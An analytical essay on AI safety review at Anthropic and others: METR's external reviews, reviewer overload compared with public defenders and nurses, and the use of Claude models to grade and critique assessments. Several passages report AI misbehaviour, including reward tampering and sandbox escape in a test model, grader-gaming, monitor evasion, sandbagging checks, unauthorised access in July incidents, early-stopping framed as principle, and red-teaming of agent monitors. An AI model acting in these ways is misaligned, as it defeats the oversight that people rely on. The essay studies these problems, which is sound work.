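Anthropic's policy commits it to hiring a third party each year to check whether it followed its procedures. The company's own review of its first year under the policy found lapses that such a check might also catch. Safety tests had finished three days after a three-month deadline, and some had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the deadline to six months, partly to avoid rushed work.

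Someone checking off commitments would easily have found the missed deadline, but would have had to understand the tests to notice the missing techniques. Leaving those techniques out could have made a model look less dangerous than it was. A procedural check can confirm that the officer and the board received the report, but not that the report was right.

Anthropic provides for external review of the substance of its risk reports. The reviewer receives a private version, redacted only as needed to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights. The reviewer then publishes comments on the evidence, the reasoning, the level of risk and whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. The reviewer must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish criticism of the report or the company.

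Anthropic sets stricter conditions for these reviewers than any it publishes for its own staff. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the work and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. No employee could meet this condition, since a salary is a financial interest. The individuals and those above them must also have no close personal relationship with anyone at the company, including as relatives, romantic partners or housemates. Anthropic also wants reviewers who have a reputation for candour to protect, and would avoid, for example, a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

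Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve the choice. This is a better appointment process than either company describes for its internal reviewers.

The policy requires an external review only when the risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare that a report meets the second condition. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it underestimates its models, the external review that could correct the mistake is no longer required.

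The Trust can close this gap by requesting a review anyway. thezvi noted that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. Anthropic voluntarily invited METR to examine parts of that report.

Under the present timetable, even a compulsory external review would probably come too late to change the decision it examines, though it could change the next one. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers after the officer and the chief executive have approved it, within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

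### What METR found in 2026

METR has publicly reviewed more of Anthropic's internal risk assessments than any other organisation. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's *Updates* page lists about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. That makes it hard for a company to threaten METR's payroll, but METR still depends on companies for access.

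In May, METR published a review of how Anthropic's February risk report dealt with automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of the kind Anthropic used. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

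Anthropic responded by planning changes to the report, and METR wrote a second review that took those changes into account. METR (2026) published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how the changes affected the verdict. If METR had published only the second review, the February report would have looked better than it was when Anthropic first relied on it.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined part of the August report. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the data behind it. Anthropic could redact anything in their review or veto its publication, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved part of their method, but changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's own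 policy gives it less control than this over a full external review. METR expects different terms in future, now that Anthropic has announced a programme of independent evaluators with greater access.

METR had much more evidence for the two reports it published on 5 November. It spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining internal data and interviewing Anthropic's staff. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the evidence included test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three stronger than any the public had seen. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of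 its own AI in research.

Anthropic wrote in August that it did not believe its models had reached the point of compressing two years of progress into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

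METR had later data, and a speed-up is easier to see after a few more months, so a rate measured in October cannot by itself prove that Anthropic was wrong in August. But METR's criticism concerns the acceleration that was happening when Anthropic wrote the report, and METR had seen both the private and public versions. It had also warned in May that Anthropic was neglecting acceleration short of full automation. The finding does not show that anyone inside Anthropic pressured a reviewer, because an honest team with a hard measurement problem and a threshold that had just changed could have produced the same report.

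The November findings are unusually hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

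Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give other companies a roadmap, increasing the risk METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed without reading the redacted passages.

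A company that controls the evidence does not necessarily control the verdict. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR published its finding that the company's August document had understated the acceleration. This is good evidence that METR could publish unwelcome findings. Readers still have to trust METR's account of how it got from the evidence to the estimate, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

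A company's power to veto publication can also mislead the public, who see only the reviews it allows. Suppose outsiders complete ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and companies block two of those three. The public sees eight reviews, one of them unfavourable, and concludes that about 13% of reviews are unfavourable when the true share is 30%. These numbers are invented, and there is no sign that Anthropic has blocked a review by METR. Participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could also withdraw without public notice. Such terms probably persuaded more companies to join. If companies agreed to announce the start of every review and any withdrawal, readers could count the missing reviews without seeing confidential information.

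Outsiders can also test the safeguards internal reviewers rely on. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR, both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Even an independent internal reviewer would have been too confident if they had relied on that monitoring to judge a model safe.

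## Declining, postponing or reassigning a review

The reviewer who has 40 hours for three launches needs 50 more, and rules on appointing and dismissing reviewers don't add time. Someone has to decide how to handle the work that doesn't fit. The options range from testing less and disclosing it, which a reviewer can do alone, to stopping new work across the company, which requires an executive. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a procedure for choosing among these options. Lawyers and nurses have such procedures because courts and hospitals keep assigning them clients and patients they cannot easily turn away.

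| Remedy | Who would normally order it | What it fixes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the scope | The reviewer or the head of the review team | Frees hours for the riskiest questions | The fault is in the part nobody tested |
| Give a qualified opinion | The reviewer | Tells the decision-maker what is missing | Readers get used to the caveats |
| Postpone | Whoever sets the launch date | Gives the reviewer the missing hours | More work arrives during the delay |
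| Add staff | Whoever controls the budget | Removes the shortage | New people need training or have the wrong skills |
| Reassign | The reviewer's manager | Relieves one overloaded person | Everyone else is full too |
| Recuse | The reviewer, after someone else has checked the reason | Removes a conflict of interest | Colleagues have the same conflict |
| Decline | The reviewer, if the company's rules allow it | Protects reviews already under way | The model goes out with no review |
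| Halt new work | A senior executive or the board | Stops the backlog growing | Work piles up behind the halt |

### Testing less and saying so

A reviewer short of time could test only what has changed since the last voice model. That is sensible if the decision-maker knows about it. A useful report would list the skipped tests and the assumption that made skipping them seem safe, such as "We did not test for help with weapons, because the underlying model is the same as in March." An engineer who knows the underlying model changed in April can then object.

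In 2024, Anthropic's reviewers left basic techniques out of some tests. Anthropic says the internal Capability Report disclosed these gaps, so readers could allow for them.

Auditors of company accounts have stricter rules for reviews they cannot complete. If they cannot get enough evidence about one part of the accounts, they issue a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for that part. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, they issue a disclaimer, which states that they cannot give an opinion. Similarly, a safety reviewer who spent ten hours on a 30-hour review might honestly issue a qualified opinion, but one who spent only two hours should state that they cannot give one.

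A qualified safety review may alarm nobody, unlike a qualified opinion on a company's accounts, which can alarm its lenders. Few people outside the company will see the review, and the decision-maker may stop noticing a caveat that has appeared in ten reports. A company could give such reviews more weight by requiring the board to approve any release that rests on a disclaimer.

### More time and more people

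In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. An earlier round had finished three days late, and the company said the delay improved it because staff used the extra time to refine their methods.

If a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear at any point between two rounds, the longer interval raises the average wait until the next round from six weeks to three months. This delay is worthwhile only if unhurried tests catch enough of what rushed ones would miss, and Anthropic published no comparison. Since the teams had overrun by three days, a two-week grace period might have been enough.

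Adding staff removes the shortage itself. AI tools can also add capacity, but they bring their own problems. A company can move people quickly when its leaders want to. In April 2026, Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had by early summer. Exit criteria make it harder for managers to call people back as soon as the next launch gets close.

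These engineers helped harden Anthropic's own systems as part of the company-wide effort and did not join the safety reviewers. The effort blocked outbound traffic from the company's computing clusters by default, for example, and cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. A product engineer can learn this security work much faster than virology.

Extra people can help only with problems that someone has identified, and Anthropic later acknowledged that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those that outside organisations run. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from a misconfigured outside test environment.

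### Handing the work to someone else

Reassignment works when one reviewer has no time left and another does. It adds some hours because the new reviewer has to catch up. If the first reviewer has spent 10 hours on the voice model and a colleague needs 5 to read the notes, the remaining 20 hours of work become 25.

Reassigning a review doesn't help when every reviewer already has a full workload. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *State ex rel. Missouri Public Defender Commission v. Waters* (2012) records why the state's public defenders did not move lawyers between offices. Their counsel testified that every office had too many cases, so moving lawyers would be like "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

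Recusal removes a conflict of interest, such as the reviewer's stake in the weapons filter, but someone else still has to do the review, which is difficult to arrange when everyone has the same conflict. The St. Joseph Post (2023) reported that all the judges in Cole County recused themselves from a lawsuit challenging Missouri's waiting list for public defenders, and the state's Supreme Court had to appoint another judge. A company that pays all its reviewers partly in shares might likewise have to find a reviewer outside the company.

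An overloaded reviewer who must choose which review to cut short can have a conflict of interest, because the choice affects their own workload. They can give that decision to someone whose workload it won't affect. Recusal from all the reviews would be pointless, since nobody would then do them.

### How lawyers turn work down

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 06-441* (2006) sets out what public defenders should do when they have too many cases to represent every client competently. Their first duty is to existing clients, so they should decline new cases before withdrawing from current ones. The opinion gives no numerical limit on caseloads. Whether a workload is excessive depends on the number and complexity of the cases and on the lawyer's experience, support and other duties.

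A lawyer in a public defender's office who has too many cases first asks the supervisor for help. With the supervisor's approval, the lawyer can give up other duties such as management, refuse new cases, or transfer current ones to a colleague who has time for them. The office counts as a single law firm, so it can usually reassign cases internally. If the supervisor does not help, the lawyer takes the problem to more senior managers, up to the head of the office.

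How much work is too much is often arguable, so the defender can ordinarily rely on a supervisor's answer if it is reasonable and the supervisor made a conscientious effort to reach it. If the answer is unreasonable, the defender should go to the office's governing board, if it has one, and then ask the court for permission to withdraw from enough cases to represent the remaining clients properly. If the court refuses, the defender may appeal but must meanwhile keep working and do everything feasible for the client.

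Supervisors must monitor each lawyer's workload. When it is excessive, they must reassign cases or other duties and stop assigning new ones. They should also support a lawyer who asks the court for relief, and find extra resources if the court refuses. A supervisor who knows that a lawyer cannot do the work competently and takes no reasonable action is responsible for the resulting breach of the rules. In a Maryland case that the association cites, a supervising lawyer broke the rules by giving a subordinate too many cases, some the day before trial and some too complex for the subordinate's experience.

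That shared responsibility would be useful at an AI company, because a manager loses nothing by assigning a fourth launch if only the reviewer is blamed for a missed fault. The last step is harder to copy. A defender can appeal to a judge outside the office, but a reviewer who has reached the board has nobody left to ask inside the company. The American Bar Association (2010) later published more detailed guidelines because the 2006 opinion lacked a full plan of action.

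Refusing work without following the proper steps can lead to penalties. In a 1996 Missouri case, a trial judge refused an overloaded lawyer more time to prepare and ordered the lawyer to proceed. The lawyer walked out, and the judge held the lawyer in contempt. An appeal court sympathised with the lawyer over the workload but upheld the principle that lawyers must challenge an order through the courts instead of disobeying it.

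### Safe harbor for nurses in Texas

A nurse who refuses an unsafe assignment may leave patients with nobody to care for them, but one who accepts it may lose their licence if something goes wrong. Under a Texas law called "safe harbor", a nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would violate their duty to patients, perhaps because they have too many, can ask in writing for a peer review committee to rule on it. The nurse must ask before starting the work, or when conditions change during the shift.

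The nurse may then carry out the assignment while the committee considers the request. The employer may not punish the nurse for asking, and the state's Board of Nursing may not discipline the nurse for doing the contested work in the meantime. Outright refusal is for more serious cases, such as when the nurse lacks the basic skills to do the job without exposing patients to an unjustifiable risk of harm.

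A safety reviewer who has only ten hours for a voice model review that needs 30 could do the review under written protest, without being blamed for problems the other 20 hours would have uncovered. The protest would also leave a record, so a board could see if the same team had protested six times in a quarter.

But safe harbor protects the nurse much better than the patient, because the committee can take up to 14 days to decide and the shift will be over by then. Likewise, a reviewer's protest would not protect the people who use the voice model on Monday unless it also delayed the launch.

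### Missouri's limit on new cases

Missouri's public defenders tried refusing new work as an office. Under a rule their commission adopted, an office that exceeded its maximum caseload for three consecutive months could declare limited availability. It first had to give the local court a month's notice and meet judges and prosecutors to look for a solution. It could then turn down new appointments each month once it reached its limit.

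The Springfield office, which served three counties, gave notice in January 2010. Meetings in March and April failed because nobody offered a concession. The state's Supreme Court later appointed an official to investigate, who found that nobody had been obliged to agree or had any particular incentive to. The office reached its July limit on the 21st. A week later Judge John Waters assigned it a defendant anyway, reasoning that the Constitution required a lawyer and that there was no realistic alternative.

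In July 2012 the Supreme Court of Missouri ruled 4–3 that Waters should have followed the commission's rule. It held that a judge may not appoint a lawyer the judge knows cannot defend the client effectively. But the public defenders could not choose which categories of case to refuse. Judges had to decide the order of cases, for example by giving priority to serious charges and to defendants who could not get bail. The majority accepted that delaying cases could make victims wait longer for justice and innocent defendants wait longer for acquittal, and might let some guilty people go free because their trials came too late.

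Reviewers at an AI company should be able to say when they can't take on another review, because they know how many hours they have. Someone else can decide whether a voice model matters more than a chat model.

Within days of the ruling, Missouri's prosecutors denied that the defenders had a caseload crisis, as Carroll (2012) reports in *MO prosecutors take issue with state court decision on PD caseload controls*. A year later, in *Section 600.062* of the Missouri Revised Statutes (2013), the legislature abolished the power to turn cases away because an office had exceeded a caseload standard. Instead, a district defender could ask the presiding judge for a conference about the caseloads of individual lawyers, "but not the entire office". A similar rule would help a review team with one overloaded biologist, but not a team in which everyone is overloaded.

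The shortage remained. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court disciplined a veteran defender who had neglected six clients while seriously ill and carrying a huge caseload. KCUR (2017) reported that other defenders increasingly feared similar punishment and that their standoff with judges was growing. Courts began putting defendants on waiting lists that year. More than 4,600 people were waiting, according to a 2019 lawsuit described in Courthouse News' *Missouri judge asked to toss case over public defender wait list*. St. Louis Public Radio's *Missouri's Public Defender Funding Is At The Fore After Big Court Win* (2021) reported that nearly 600 had waited over a year, many of them in jail.

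Extra funding cleared Missouri's waiting list for public defenders. Techdirt's *Missouri Judge Says State's Public Defender Waiting List Is Unconstitutional* reports that the state added $3.6 million to the defenders' budget, which paid for 53 more lawyers, or about $68,000 each. The judge ruled on the waiting list even though it was empty, because the legislature approves such funds only one year at a time. According to Justia's *Missouri court strikes down waiting list for public defenders*, the state may no longer use a list to keep an eligible defendant without a lawyer for more than two weeks.

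The argument in Missouri over who should bear the burden of the shortage lasted almost a decade, and the burden fell on people who had no say. Approval by default at an AI company would likewise leave the public to bear the consequences of having too few reviewers.

### Florida's 60-day order

In 2008, the public defender's office in Miami-Dade County asked to stop taking new felony cases except those that carried the death penalty. It had 105 lawyers for 45,055 new and reopened cases, or about 429 each. Its noncapital felony lawyers had been handling around 400 cases each for years, while professional bodies recommended limits of 100 to 200.

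Judge Stanford Blake granted less than the office had requested, allowing it to decline only third-degree felonies, the least serious kind, which made up about 60% of felony filings. Florida Bar News reports that the order was to last 60 days, with weekly status reports, followed by another hearing. Blake also named another state office to represent the affected defendants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Reassignment and Consolidation of Public Defender's Motions*.

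This was the best-designed refusal in these cases because it covered the least serious work, had an end date and named a substitute. Nobody found out whether it worked, because the state appealed before the 60 days were up and the case didn't reach a final ruling until May 2013.

The Supreme Court of Florida then agreed that an office could seek relief for all its lawyers at once, without proving harm to each client. Two dissenting justices thought the office should have to prove actual or imminent harm. The majority sent the case back to the trial court to check whether the overload still existed nearly five years later. According to the ABA Journal's *Miami-Dade's overburdened PD's office may decline new clients, Florida court says*, the county's chief prosecutor said that circumstances had "dramatically changed". If an AI company took even five weeks to rule on a reviewer's complaint,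 it would often have released the model by then.

The judges decided a second lawyer's case at the same time, and it included good evidence of overload. The lawyer had 36 years' experience and was among the best in the office, but had not visited the scene of the alleged crime, taken any depositions, or looked for defence witnesses. A list of undone tasks like this is more persuasive than a count of cases, and a safety reviewer can write one in half an hour.

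### Anthropic's month-long freeze

The clearest case of an AI company halting new work to let review catch up is Anthropic's, which involved training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. An automated system checked environments before and during training, and a person had to judge each one it flagged. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the system could vet them, and faults were appearing faster than people could filter them out or fix them.

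In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which could teach it to hide its thinking. Staff traced this to several misconfigurations in the software that ran the environments.

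In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. The teams responsible for quality and monitoring rebuilt the software and the review process, and introduced a specification that every environment and reward had to meet, while the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could be used in another training run.

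The freeze stopped the backlog from growing and had the builders address faults in their own work, so reviewers did not have to find and explain every one. Extra reviewers alone would not have achieved either. The effect on the release schedule may have been modest, since Anthropic mentions a halt to changes, not to training, and it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June.

Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The monitors missed other flawed environments altogether. The company does not say how often either happened, or whether the reviewers were in a hurry. They may have been rushed, or they may have fallen into the habit of dismissing warnings. If nine in ten warnings are false alarms, a reviewer who dismisses every one is right 90% of the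 time but lets every flagged fault through. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning and expects to work with the environments' builders to make the warnings more accurate.

To see what these faults could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, this model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that the reviews matter, but it exaggerates the effect of missing one fault because all 80 environments were flawed.

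After the July incidents, Anthropic used narrower halts. It paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and at the end of August some were still waiting for a person to review them. It also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Pausing tests makes them safer but leaves reviewers knowing less about the new model while the pause lasts, so it makes sense only if the model's release is delayed too.

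### When a refusal backfires

Declining a review can be worse than doing a poor one. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10% of planned releases have a serious fault and that a full review finds 80% of those faults. Suppose also that a ten-hour review finds 40%. Then 2% of releases go out with a serious fault after a full review, 6% after a hurried one and 10% after none. If the reviewer declines, the company may postpone the launch until someone can do a full review, or it may go ahead without one. With a probability *p* of postponement, the expected share of faulty releases is:

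2% × *p* + 10% × (1 − *p*)

This equals 6% when *p* is one half. On these invented numbers, a reviewer should decline only if refusing is more likely than not to lead to a postponement. A reviewer who expects the launch to go ahead anyway would do better to spend the ten hours and write a disclaimer. If the company's rules require every launch to wait for a review, *p* is 1 and declining is the safer choice.

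A substitute may know less than the person who declined. Judge Waters worried that private lawyers might lack the expertise to defend people accused of serious felonies. But the substitute should be compared with an expert who is short of time. If a generalist with 30 hours would find half the faults and the expert with ten hours would find 40%, the generalist is the better choice unless the faults the generalist misses are the dangerous ones. In Springfield, private lawyers volunteered to take less serious criminal cases, an arrangement the Supreme Court of Missouri praised. A review team can similarly reassign the chat model's routine tests and keep the biology work.

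People can also claim overload for tactical reasons. A reviewer who dislikes a launch might say they lack time because that is easier than proving the launch is dangerous. Scott Burns, who led the national association of district attorneys, made this complaint about Florida, telling the ABA Journal that any prosecutor or public defender could claim to be overburdened.

Some of the suspicion was reasonable. A lower Florida court had noted that the Miami-Dade office had hired no new lawyers since 2005 despite receiving money for them. In Missouri, the Springfield Business Journal reported that the office's 20 lawyers expected 2,433 hours of work in the month it stopped taking new cases. That is about 122 hours each, less than a normal working month, so whether the office was full depended on how much time its lawyers needed for everything else. They may well have needed the remaining hours,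 but an outsider would want to see records of how they were spent.

The American Bar Association allows lawyers to avoid a court appointment only if good cause "objectively exists". A review team can meet that test by recording its hours and listing its unfinished work before a disputed launch comes up. A time limit on the postponement also makes a false claim less useful, since a reviewer who invents an overload gains only a few weeks before having to show the figures again.

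Managers can also use delay tactically. An executive who schedules three launches for the same Friday can later blame the reviewers for being slow. The person who rules on a claim of overload should therefore be neither the reviewer who made it nor anyone with a stake in the launch.

### A procedure a company could adopt

The following procedure is a synthesis of these cases. No company or professional body is known to use it in this form.

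1. **Count the hours in advance.** Each month the head of the review team records how many hours the reviewers have, by specialism, and how many the planned reviews need.
2. **Report a shortage in writing.** A reviewer who cannot finish lists the hours missing and the tests that nobody will have time to run. The company may not punish anyone for a report made in good faith.
3. **Try the small remedies first.** Within two working days, the head of the team removes other duties, moves work to a qualified colleague or narrows a low-risk review. The first page of the report states anything left out.
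4. **Send what remains to someone neutral.** A person with no stake in the launch, such as the head of internal audit, has two more working days to choose between a postponement, extra staff and a named substitute. The launch waits for that decision and for the review.
5. **Let the reviewer work under protest.** If executives insist on an early release, the reviewer does what is possible and issues a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, without taking the blame for tests there was no time to run. A reviewer who lacks the expertise may refuse altogether.
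6. **Make the executive sign.** Whoever releases a model without a full review signs the list of missing tests, and the board receives it before the release.
7. **Halt new work if the overload persists.** After three consecutive months above capacity, the team accepts no new reviews except for urgent safety fixes, and models without a review stay unreleased. The board sets conditions for ending the halt and looks at it again after 60 days.

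## Using AI models to do the reviewing

An overloaded team can also finish its reviews faster by giving part of the work to AI models. Anthropic's system cards describe models that run and repair tests, grade answers, read transcripts, help analyse results and criticise the draft assessment. A person still has to check the result of each of these jobs.

| Work given to a model | What it saves | What a person still has to check |
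|---|---|---|
| Running and repairing tests | Days of debugging when test software breaks | Whether a repair changed what the test measures |
| Grading answers | Marking thousands of answers by hand | A sample of the grades, including answers the model passed |
| Reading transcripts | More reading than any team could do | Some original transcripts, including ones the model found unremarkable |
| Drafting findings | Hours of analysis and writing | Whether each claim follows from the results |
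| Criticising the draft | A search through months of internal discussion | Whether the criticism is right, and what nobody wrote down |

### Reading and grading

AI models save reviewers the most time on reading. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. An earlier model, Opus 4.7, summarised them and scored each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Several researchers then read summaries and some of the related transcripts. At two minutes each, 300,000 transcripts would take one person 10,000 hours to read, or about five working years. Anthropic estimated that the whole alignment assessment took over a hundred hours of expert time.

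In its search, Anthropic found that in about one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 speculated about what would please a grader, even where that differed from what the task was meant to achieve. People might have missed this, since someone who read 500 transcripts at random would have had a 61% chance of seeing no example.

Opus 4.7 scored the summaries, so details missing from a summary could not affect the score. The finding is also a problem for anyone who relies on AI graders, because a model that reasons about its grader may learn to produce work that only looks good. Monitoring of internal use found very rare cases in which Opus 4.8 tried to get around an AI grader instead of doing what the grader asked.

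*Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a smaller grading job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests and looked for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). A researcher checked every case that Sonnet 4.5 scored above a low threshold and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledged that the review could easily have missed a subtle case, in which the model never wrote down its intention.

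Researchers who check only the transcripts an AI grader flagged can find its false alarms but none of its misses. To estimate the misses, someone has to read a random sample of the transcripts the grader passed. If they read *n* of these and find nothing wrong, the share of bad transcripts among all those passed is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Reading 300 and finding no problems would therefore put the share below about 1%. Reading that many takes a few days, and a hurried team could easily skip it.

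### The Opus 4.6 disclosure

The February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 includes a short passage on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Under that pressure, Anthropic staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the company's coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence "the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

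Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was not significant. It believed that models trained under its current practices were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But it warned that as models improve and schedules stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand, or rely on a model for tasks that affect whether a test can be trusted. Anthropic said it was monitoring this risk and developing ways to reduce it. In the passage, it did not describe those methods or say how many changes the model had made to the test software, or how many of those changes a person had read.

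The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals came from tests run on software that Opus 4.6 had helped repair. Outside testers provided only a limited check. According to thezvi, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early snapshot, and the testing organisation Apollo Research did not reach a formal assessment.

The first reason rests on a general belief about training, which may well be correct. But Anthropic reported in the same card that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors. This ability doesn't show that the model tends to use it, but it makes a clean result from an automated monitor less reassuring.

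Both reasons also concern deliberate interference, but a model can spoil a test without any hidden goal. If asked to fix a test that keeps crashing, it might remove the hard case that causes the crash. If scores then rise, the company may apply protections it did not need. If a repair instead makes the tested model fail tasks it could have completed, reviewers may clear a dangerous model. A person in a hurry can make the same mistakes, but usually makes fewer changes in a day, so a colleague has some chance of reading them.

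thezvi asked how anyone can trust the evaluation if Claude is always evaluating Claude. The worry was that advanced models might favour or even collude with one another, and that nobody would notice. Anthropic had tested for favouritism by labelling transcripts as the work of Claude or of another model. After allowing for the content, it found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had only a small bias towards themselves. thezvi did not think this settled the matter, because a model may recognise Claude's writing whatever the label. Although thezvi thought Anthropic's process was breaking down, they agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6.

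### A Claude model comments on the draft

Two months later, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview whether a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 4.7 system card misrepresented anything important or left out significant concerns. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, a commentary on the card, Mythos Preview could also read the relevant staff discussions on Slack. Anthropic printed the model's answer in the card.

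Mythos Preview called the draft a fair summary, but added that some of the opening bullet points were milder than the detailed sections below them or the language researchers had used while working. It also wrote that staff had put the assessment together "under real time pressure". They had wanted more time to resolve open questions, particularly about what happened when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. This suppression increased deception slightly more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and staff could not fully explain why. They also had less evidence from internal use than for some previous releases. Anthropic replied that it broadly agreed, according to natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*.

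The public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI's testers had felt rushed over GPT-4o. Here, Anthropic published a similar complaint in its own safety document, which is a real gain in openness. But the complaint gave staff no more time, because it arrived when the draft was nearly finished and Anthropic released the model anyway.

Anthropic described the arrangement for Opus 4.8 in more detail. Mythos Preview had access to many internal Slack channels, including the vast majority of the discussion about the assessment, and could have other AI agents investigate particular points. Anthropic wanted high-level criticism rather than a check for typos. It told the reviewer that Anthropic would not publish competitively sensitive information, details that could help people misuse the model, or claims it could not support. It also told the reviewer not to read about earlier reviews of this kind.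 Without that instruction, Mythos Preview had found its own review of the Opus 4.7 card and written a very similar one.

This time Mythos Preview found no false statements and no sign that anyone had left things out in bad faith, but it identified three weak points:

- Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.8's speculation about graders did not affect its outward behaviour, but no test looked specifically for a model gaming its training.
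- Staff had discussed a habit of stopping work early and presenting this as a matter of principle, and the draft did not clearly connect the evidence for it.
- One claim about late training needed confirmation that someone had checked the version Anthropic was going to release.

Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of the first problem.

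The practice has continued. Anthropic included a section with the same title in a June 2026 card, and in July a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, reviewed the draft for Opus 5. According to its review, the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, although internal reports suggested that Opus 5 could pass the agents' claims on to users without verifying them. In the model's assessment, the draft also understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft, but filling the gap on work with multiple agents requires more testing, and Anthropic said it planned to analyse such work in future.

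Neither the Opus 4.8 review nor the Opus 5 review mentions time pressure. Staff may have had enough time, or they may have been short of time and not complained about it on Slack.

This kind of review is good at comparing what a company publishes with what its staff said to each other. A human auditor could do the same but would need weeks to read the messages. A model's review cannot find a danger that nobody noticed, and it depends on people writing frankly in channels that they know a model will search. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, wrote its instructions, chose what it could read and decided whether to publish its answer, so the review is much less independent than the model's lack of shares or a career might suggest.

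### Meta's automated product reviews

In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to use AI to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human assessors considered matters such as privacy and harm to children, and had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from the AI, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements.

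Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. The documents NPR had seen suggested that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that it needed fewer people there with more automation.

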